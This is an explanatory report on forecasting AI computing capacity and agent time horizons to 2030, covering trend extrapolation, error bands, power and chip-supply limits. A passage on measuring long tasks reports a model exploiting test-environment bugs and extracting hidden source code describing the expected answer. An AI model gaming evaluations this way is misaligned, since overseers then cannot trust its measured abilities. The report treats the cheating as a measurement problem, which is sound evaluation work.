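# Forecasting AI When the Trends Behind It Interact

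## What it means for trends to interact

AI forecasters estimate how fast AI systems will improve and how much hardware companies will install to train and run them. Most of their numerical forecasts rely on trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast a quantity has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate, without modelling the causes. This treats each quantity separately, but the trends behind AI progress affect one another. Electricity supply limits how many chips a company can use, and the money investors are willing to provide limits how many it can buy. How much they will provide depends in turn on how fast AI is improving.

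A forecaster might ask a two-part question about the end of 2030. How much AI computing capacity will the world have installed, and how long a task will AI agents (systems that carry out many-step work on their own) then be able to finish? Computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power available to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research organization METR measures the length of task an agent can finish by its time horizon. This is how long skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a five-hour horizon at that rate succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a professional five hours.

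Both quantities have grown exponentially, so a forecaster can fit a line to each and read off a value for 2030. But a line fitted to compute data doesn't show whether anyone can supply the electricity the chips would need. In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the rate since 2022 in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that stock would grow a hundredfold in under four years. If chips became no more efficient, it would then need about 200 times as much electricity as New York City. Chips do get more efficient, so the real figure would be lower.

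### Chips without power

Two trends interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so forecasters can't calculate their effects separately and add them.

Suppose a company owns chips that need 10 gigawatts but has only 6 gigawatts of power. It runs 6 gigawatts' worth of chips and leaves the rest idle. Buying 2 more gigawatts of chips wouldn't change that, but securing 2 more gigawatts of power would let it run 8. Power is the bottleneck, the input in shortest supply, which limits the total so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Epoch AI puts an H100 at about $25,000 and 700 watts, so 2 more gigawatts of H100s would cost this company roughly $71 billion and sit unused.

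In that first step the separate gains happen to add up, since chips bring 0 gigawatts, power brings 2, and both together bring 2. With larger steps they don't. If the company adds 6 gigawatts of power and no new chips, it runs out of chips at 10 and gains only 4. If it also adds the 2 gigawatts of chips, it gains 6, which is more than the separate gains of 0 and 4 combined.

| Chips owned (GW) | Power available (GW) | Chips running (GW) | Gain over the start (GW) |
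|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The same 2 gigawatts of chips add nothing in the second row and 2 gigawatts in the last, so their value depends on how much power the company has.

Chips and power are complements, meaning each is more valuable when a company has more of the other. Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other, such as grid power and power from on-site gas turbines. They also interact, but having more of one makes the other less valuable. The company at the start of the example could use 4 more gigawatts from either source, but if it arranged 4 from each, it would still gain only 4 in total because it has no chips for the rest.

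### Two senses of "adding"

Forecasters often say they add up trends, which can mean two different operations. The harmless one is splitting a growth rate into factors whose logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total. For example, the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, splits growth in the world's stock of compute into better chips (1.35 times a year) and more chips (1.65 times a year). Their product is about 2.23, which the forecast states as 2.25. The natural logarithms of the two rates are about 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 0.80, the logarithm of 2.23. This holds for any product, whatever its causes, and it can also be used to calculate a missing factor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that compute per watt rose by about a third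 each year.

The dispute begins when a forecaster changes one growth rate and holds the others fixed, which assumes that the rates are independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into a single growth rate of about tenfold a year for "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose that tenfold growth consists of 4 times from compute, the paper's figure for the largest training runs, and 2.5 times from algorithms. If compute growth falls from 4 to 2 and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 5 times a year, or 625 times in four years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, so that the logarithm of its growth rate also halves, effective compute grows only about 3.2 times a year, or 100 times in four years. Both forecasts fit the same past data, but they differ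 by a factor of about six.

It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. The answer depends on whether algorithms and compute are substitutes or complements. Algorithmic efficiency is defined as the amount of compute needed to reach a given performance, so a better algorithm saves compute, which makes the two look like substitutes. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured savings appear only at large scale. It estimates that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which current language models use, and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. The estimate extrapolates beyond the paper's own experiments, so it is suggestive at best, but if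 it is right, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from better algorithms.

### The chain from capital to capability and back

The links that matter for 2030 form a feedback loop. Capital buys chips, chips need power, and the two together provide computing capacity. More capacity makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems bring in revenue, and revenue attracts more capital. The loop can strengthen a change or weaken it. A company whose models sell well can buy more compute for the next model, while one whose models disappoint may have to offer lenders a higher return. The amounts of money involved have grown quickly. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.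 Population aging affects the loop from outside by changing how many people are available to work and how much the population saves and can therefore lend.

### A number, a probability or a set of scenarios

How a forecaster should handle these links depends on the forecast's purpose. Someone planning a power station may want a number, such as how many million H100-equivalents there will be at the end of 2030. Including interactions is then worth the extra effort only if the resulting forecast is closer to the outcome than the baseline, a single-trend forecast.

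Ignoring a link between trends can make a probability forecast wrong even when every separate estimate is sound. Suppose the world reaches some level of compute only if chip production and power supply both keep to their trends, and each has a 60% chance of doing so. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. But if the same investors pay for both, power might keep to its trend in 90% of the cases in which chips do. That 90% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given another, written P(power | chips). The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. In cross-impact methods, which go back to the 1960s, forecasters ask experts how each event or trend changes the others and combine the answers into a forecast or a set of scenarios.

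The remaining option is to set probabilities aside and ask only which futures are internally consistent. Chip sales cannot triple while power supply stays flat, efficiency does not improve and every data center runs at full load, so a planner can rule out that future without knowing how likely any part of it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, recommend using AI forecasts in roughly this way, to structure scenarios. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance does not help an official who needs to know whether a particular policy would change that figure. They would rather have forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment. Answering such questions requires some view of how the trends connect.

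### What a fitted line already contains

A good argument for leaving interactions out of a forecast is that past ones have already affected the data. If power shortages held back compute in some years, the fitted growth rate is lower, and if rising revenue paid for more chips, it is higher. A trend line fitted to the data therefore includes the average effect of every past interaction, even those nobody has identified. Modelling interactions separately can improve the forecast only if they are about to change.

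Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give this argument a mathematical form. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as laboratories spend compute on experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find over time. If training and experimental compute grow in step, the model reduces to one line:

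growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% more effective compute, λ is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. All growth rates are logarithmic. Nobody needs to measure the three constants individually, because their combined value is the past growth of the horizon divided by the past growth of compute, and both are on record. As long as compute grows at its old pace, the formula gives the same forecast as extrapolating the old trend. If compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon also halves.

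Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the formula predicts that agents will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, rather than 2029 as the unmodified trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

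How much to trust this depends partly on whether γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the relationship flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and they do not consider two families decisive evidence.

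The more serious doubt is that the model leaves out the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress. It assumes that compute for experiments limits this progress, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up without more hardware. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as instrumental in creating itself. If AI's contribution to its own development keeps growing, it could offset part of a compute slowdown, and the 2033 date would be too late.

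A forecaster who departs from the baseline has to be right about which link will change and in which direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she had raised it because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor, and she judged her forecast much too low. Anyone who had lowered the trend that January to allow for shortages would have adjusted in the wrong direction. METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,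 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A change in the trend could be well under way before the data showed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that compute per leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. Experts disagree about what happens after that, mainly over whether energy and a shortage of good training data will force a change of approach. A forecast for the end of 2030 therefore falls close to the point where experts begin to disagree.

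## Extrapolating each trend on its own

A baseline should be simple enough that two forecasters with the same data would arrive at the same number. Building one takes five steps: choose the quantity, choose the period to fit, fit a growth rate, add an error band and state the forecast. The fitting is routine, but the choices of quantity and period can change the forecast severalfold over the four years to the end of 2030.

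Because compute and time horizons grow exponentially, the forecaster fits a straight line to the natural logarithms of the observations. If the line rises by b a year, the quantity multiplies by e^b each year and doubles every ln 2 ÷ b years. If the quantity grows 3.3 times a year, b is 1.19 and the doubling time is seven months. If it grows 2.5 times a year, b is 0.92 and the doubling time is nine months.

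Extending a trend as a straight line on a log scale assumes that growth will stay exponential. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the early points would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Extrapolation has the same limitation, because data from before a slowdown cannot show where it will come.

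### Why the error band widens

The usual model behind an error band is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the quantity, y, rises by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

A shock never wears off. If growth falls short one year, the next year's growth starts from a lower level, and so does every later year's. After τ years the accumulated shocks have a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ, usually as the average of m past yearly changes, and that estimate has a variance of σ²/m. The same mistake about μ recurs every year in the same direction, so after τ years it contributes σ²τ²/m. Together:

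variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variance in forecast error that comes from misjudging the drift grows with the square of the forecast's length. It exceeds the variance from random shocks once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a version of this model to the costs of 53 technologies. In their version the shocks are correlated, so a fast year tends to follow a fast year. Errors then cancel less often, which widens the band. They made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and how far ahead they were forecasting, the errors followed a single distribution. A forecaster with only a few years of data on one technology can therefore use the others to estimate the shape of the band. However, their data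 cover costs, and the amount of compute in the world also depends on how much companies choose to buy.

### Two growth rates for compute

In January, Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. In October 2026, it published a second estimate of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Over four years, compute would grow by a factor of about 119 at the January rate and about 39 at the October rate.

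Both the January and October rates describe additions to computing capacity, and they differ mainly in the period they cover. The January estimate is worded as a rate for computing capacity and the October one as a rate for new capacity, but according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Epoch AI fitted both to the compute sold each quarter.

The quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists for Nvidia, the largest supplier, explain the gap. They rose only from about 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, then reached about 450,000, nearly six times as many, by the fourth quarter of 2023. Epoch AI attributes that surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to the new H100 chip with which Nvidia met it. It finds slower growth since. The rate of 3.3 is an average over one almost flat year,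 one year of nearly sixfold growth and two years of slower growth, and sales did not grow at that rate in any of them.

Coverage also changed. The same list covers AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips only from 2024, although some of them were on sale earlier. These chips make up a quarter of the total for the first quarter of 2024, so summing the whole list would count part of the new coverage as growth.

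The 90% confidence interval around the January rate ran from 2.7 to 4.1, and the October rate lies outside it. Such an interval covers the uncertainty of the fit within the chosen period, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the period includes a one-off surge. The rate since 2024 is the better starting point for 2030, because a forecast shouldn't assume a second launch like ChatGPT's.

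### The baseline for the end of 2030

A forecast also needs a starting total. Epoch AI's January figure was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the fourth quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's other estimates support the higher number. Epoch AI calculates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that buyers added 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. If the stock was 15 million at the end of 2025, these ratios imply that buyers added 3.7 million in 2024. Sales in the first three quarters of 2024 came to 3.4 million, which would leave only 0.3 million for the fourth quarter, but Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips alone added almost 0.7 million that quarter. A stock of 21.3 million implies 5.3 million for 2024, which leaves a plausible 1.9 million for the fourth quarter.

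If the stock tripled to 21.3 million, 14.2 million of that was added in 2025. In the table, yearly additions grow from that figure. Both columns use 2.5 for 2026 because the October estimate already covers most of that year.

| End of year | Added in the year, growing 2.5× (millions) | Total (millions) | Added in the year, growing 3.3× (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | 57 | 36 | 57 |
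| 2027 | 89 | 146 | 117 | 174 |
| 2028 | 222 | 367 | 387 | 561 |
| 2029 | 555 | 922 | 1,276 | 1,836 |
| 2030 | 1,387 | 2,309 | 4,210 | 6,046 |

The baseline is 2.3 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, compared with 6 billion at the January rate. The 57 million for 2026 is close to a separate estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026, and 21.3 million times 2.6 is 55 million.

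Accounting for chips that wear out would barely change the 2030 total, which would fall by only 6% even if owners scrapped everything they had bought by the end of 2027. Chips added in 2030 make up 60% of the total, so the baseline is mostly a forecast of one year's sales. It also counts every chip sold, whether or not the owners have the electricity to run it.

The σ for the error band has to be estimated from very few years. If additions grew sixfold in 2023 and between 2.5 and 2.7 times in each year since, σ is about 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. Without 2023 it falls below 0.05, which would mean that AI investment was almost perfectly predictable. A compromise value of 0.25, with the drift estimated from three past changes, gives an 80% band within a factor of about 1.4 of the forecast one year ahead and 2.7 four years ahead. The four-year baseline forecast then ranges from roughly 0.9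 to 6 billion. With a σ of 0.4 and all four changes, the range would be about 0.5 to 10 billion.

### What counts as compute

An H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. But running an AI agent also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index includes both. By that measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

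If both rates held for four years, agentic capacity would grow about 450-fold and compute 46-fold. One year of data cannot support such a projection, but a forecaster who uses H100-equivalents to estimate how many agents the world could run in 2030 may still arrive at far too low a number. Counting chips would also understate growth. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the compute in them doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

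### The time horizon

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR runs it several times on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The longest measured horizon among the public models on METR's page is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its horizons as about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%.

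The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months and expects agents to reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030. METR's fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert. In the January note, METR also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

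The next table starts from 17.4 hours in April 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 (hours) | In working years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4,700 | 2.3 |
| 6.5 months | 7,200 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 11,900 | 5.9 |
| 129 days | 180,000 | 90 |

Even the slowest row is far above METR's one month because the forecasts start from different points. METR extended its fitted line, whereas a random walk continues from the latest observation, and by April 2026 the best model was well above METR's line. Starting from the latest model is right if that lead is a lasting gain in what agents can do, but if part of the lead is measurement error, the forecast carries that error forward.

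The baseline here is 7,200 hours, or 3.6 working years, at 50% reliability, which is the middle of the long-run range. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about 1,300 hours, or eight working months. The baseline uses the long-run rate, although the one for compute uses the recent rate, because the fast rate for horizons rests on less than three years of data and would have to hold for almost five more. The uncertainty in its doubling time alone puts the 2030 horizon anywhere from 16 to 830 working years. Part of the speed-up may also come from laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whose share of their compute cannot keep rising. Over the next year or so, the faster rate is the better guide, since it reflects recent progress, and the baseline may well prove too low.

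### Measuring very long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

In March, METR (2026) tested how much its results depended on choices in the analysis, using Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the horizon to about 7 hours. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy, with about 80% of individual timings falling within a factor of three of the true length.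 Correcting for that noise might lower the model's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

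These errors matter less for a 2030 forecast than their size suggests. A measurement that is off by a factor of two shifts the date when the agent reaches any given horizon by one doubling time, or six to seven months. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or two and a half years at the long-run rate. The errors have less effect on the estimated growth rate, because METR's tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000 and an error at one end changes the slope only slightly. However, METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

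It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none involve the agent exchanging messages with a person. People usually do months-long projects with colleagues and a manager, so METR's data cannot show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could run a three-year project alone or only under normal supervision. The measure is also specific to software and research. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight.

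### A trend that hardly moves

By contrast, the United Nations' projections of the working-age population, usually people aged 15 to 64, are fairly certain through 2030. Everyone who will turn 15 by the end of 2030 is already at least 11, so future birth rates, the hardest part of a population forecast, cannot affect the total. The age range covers 50 birth years, and only about four will enter and four leave by the end of 2030. Fewer than 1% of working-age people die in a normal year, so even doubling death rates for four years would lower the world total by less than 4%. Migration can change a single country's total by more.

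The number of workers in 2030 is therefore uncertain by a few percent, while compute is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. In a model that combines the two, almost all the uncertainty about 2030 comes from compute.

### Signs that a trend is about to break

When part of a total grows faster than the total, its growth has to slow eventually. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, twice the annual growth factor of new compute. At those rates, if the largest run needed 1% of a year's new compute, the largest run four years later would need 16%, and within seven years it would need all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If their share kept growing at that proportional rate,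 they would own all of it by about the end of 2030. Some trends would have to slow much sooner. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A year of that would multiply it by about 4,000.

A change in the growth rate is a more direct sign, but noise can hide a real change or look like one. Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions of compute have slowed further since 2024. The slowdown isn't statistically significant, and it may be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. The jump in TPU shipments in the third quarter is evidence against a slowdown. A forecaster can fit the earlier and later years separately and check whether the two rates differ by more than their errors, though this test is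 weak with only a few quarters of data.

An input that grows more slowly than the output can give earlier warning of a slowdown. Since August 2024 the record for compute in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while its *AI data centers* shows the record for power capacity doubling only every ten. Compute at the record sites has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, with more efficient chips accounting for the difference. If efficiency stopped improving and power kept to its trend, the compute record would grow 28-fold in four years, compared with 116-fold if it kept to its own trend.

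## How electricity and chip supply limit each other

A simple identity gives the electricity that the baseline's 2.3 billion H100-equivalents would need at the end of 2030:

running compute = power × compute per watt

At the record-holding data centers, compute has grown 3.3 times a year and electrical capacity in gigawatts 2.3 times, which implies that compute per watt has grown about 1.4 times a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI works from satellite images and permits and probably infers some sites' compute from their power.

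World totals allow a second check. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.4 kilowatts for each of 21.3 million H100-equivalents. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, but Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts the figure at 1.7 kilowatts with servers, networking and cooling included. A lower average makes sense now because newer chips are more efficient. With a stock of only 15 million, the average would be 2 kilowatts, more than the 1.7 for an H100, which is another reason to prefer the higher total.

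### How much power the baseline needs

From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, the baseline rises 108-fold. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would provide a 5.4-fold increase, so power would have to grow 20-fold. AI data centers would then need about 600 gigawatts, half the capacity of all US power stations. The table shows the same calculation for slower growth in power.

| Growth in AI power capacity | Capacity at the end of 2030 (GW) | Compute it could run (millions of H100-equivalents) |
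|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 90 | 340 |
| 47% a year | 210 | 790 |
| 82% a year | 600 | 2,300 |

The first row follows the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that electricity use by all data centers will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centers will triple. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 has since raised the 2030 total to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). If capacity grows in step with consumption, AI data centers will have about 90 gigawatts at the end of 2030. That is enough for roughly a seventh of the baseline, well below the lower edge of its 80% band, 0.9 billion H100-equivalents.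 If efficiency improves by only 28% a year, the average for 2010 to 2024 in Epoch AI's 2024 study, the same 90 gigawatts would run 220 million H100-equivalents.

The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, which implies an abrupt slowdown. Use rose 50% in 2025, and if it rose 50% again in 2026, it would need to grow only 19% a year after that to triple by 2030. Yet the agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centers designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of over 100% a year. The IEA expects shortages to hold back growth in the next few years and sees more room for growth after 2030. Its projections for total data center electricity use matched the 17% rise in 2025, though most of that electricity went to other kinds of computing.

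Compute has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. With efficiency improving 40% a year, power has grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which is already as fast as the baseline requires. Sustaining that pace would be hard, because the world would have to add some 270 gigawatts for AI in 2030 alone. By comparison, the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, during a boom in gas-fired power.

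The IEA and Epoch AI figures for 2025 also disagree. If the stock of compute tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates, power should have slightly more than doubled, yet the IEA found a rise of only 50% in electricity use. Timing may explain part of the gap, since a chip sold in December joins the stock but uses almost no electricity that year. Many AI chips may also sit in data centers that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused. Chips waiting for power could account for the rest, but the two data sets don't show how much each explanation contributes.

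### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

A developer can take one of the largest AI data centers from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Connecting it to the grid, which utilities and grid operators control, often takes longer. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting in queues worldwide. That figure combines new supply, such as solar farms and batteries, with new demand, such as data centers, so it doesn't measure a shortage of electricity. The IEA thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect in the near term. In the United States, the average wait to connect a new power plant had reached five years by 2024, and a transmission line typically took ten.

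Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas, but they then have to wait for turbines. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 report, gives a lead time of five years for gas turbines, whose orders rose 70% in 2025. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones. A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and swings in its load, and the IEA estimates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than they use. A one-gigawatt site could therefore take up to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines that a utility might otherwise have bought. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030.

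Both routes need transformers, which change the voltage of the supply. The IEA's report gives a wait of two to three years for them, while *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives four to five. The estimates may be for different sizes of transformer. China makes more transformers than any other country. NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

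Better chips can make this shortage worse. Manufacturers fit more computing into each server rack, and by 2027 one refrigerator-sized rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The power draw of AI data centers also changes by more than half of their capacity within a second. They need batteries and specialized power electronics to handle this, so a gain in compute per watt doesn't reduce the electrical equipment they need by the same proportion.

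### Chip factories, packaging and memory

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, and it makes most of them in Taiwan. Its factories had room to make many more in 2024, when Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's yearly capacity on the production process they used. Supply was tighter at later stages of production, in packaging and memory.

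Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, handled 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023. The company planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by the end of 2024 and then grow 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to nearly 90,000. New packaging plants need specially trained staff and equipment from many suppliers, so more money alone cannot expand capacity quickly.

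A second identity turns these plans into a forecast, since the compute added each year equals the number of chips times the compute per chip. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year and that speed per chip would grow 44%. Together these give growth in new compute of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Starting from the 14.2 million H100-equivalents added in 2025, the world total at the end of 2030 would be between 0.7 and 4.3 billion. The baseline is well inside that range, so chip makers could plausibly supply it, even though the electricity projections imply that there wouldn't be enough power to run it.

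Memory supply is the most immediate threat to that conclusion. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most high-bandwidth memory, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. The IEA reports that a shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Lead times for high-end memory are one to two years, so new orders can still affect supply in 2030. In 2024 makers increased output mainly by converting lines that produced ordinary memory, which leaves fewer lines to convert. While memory is scarce, fewer chips reach data centers, which reduces the pressure on electricity supply.

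AI chip production is concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea, so a war, an earthquake or a fuel shortage in either place could stop most of it at once. Growth rates don't include this risk. Both places import nearly all their fuel, which is one reason the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 mattered to chip makers.

Export controls limit where chips can go. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory. The rules have changed repeatedly, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The largest Chinese sites still have far less compute than the largest US ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a major Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus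 2 in Tennessee.

As long as chip factories sell everything they can make, a chip that export controls keep out of China goes to another buyer, so the controls barely change the number of chips in the world. They may still reduce the amount of running compute, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has fewer advanced chips. A chip waiting for power in Virginia might have run immediately in Inner Mongolia. Restrictions on memory exports differ because they also reduce how many chips Huawei can produce.

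### The four ceilings of 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could be by 2030, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own.

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
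| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time chips take to compute and exchange results. A training run processes its data in batches, one after another, and larger models take longer per batch. Above some model size, the run would take too many months no matter how many chips it used.

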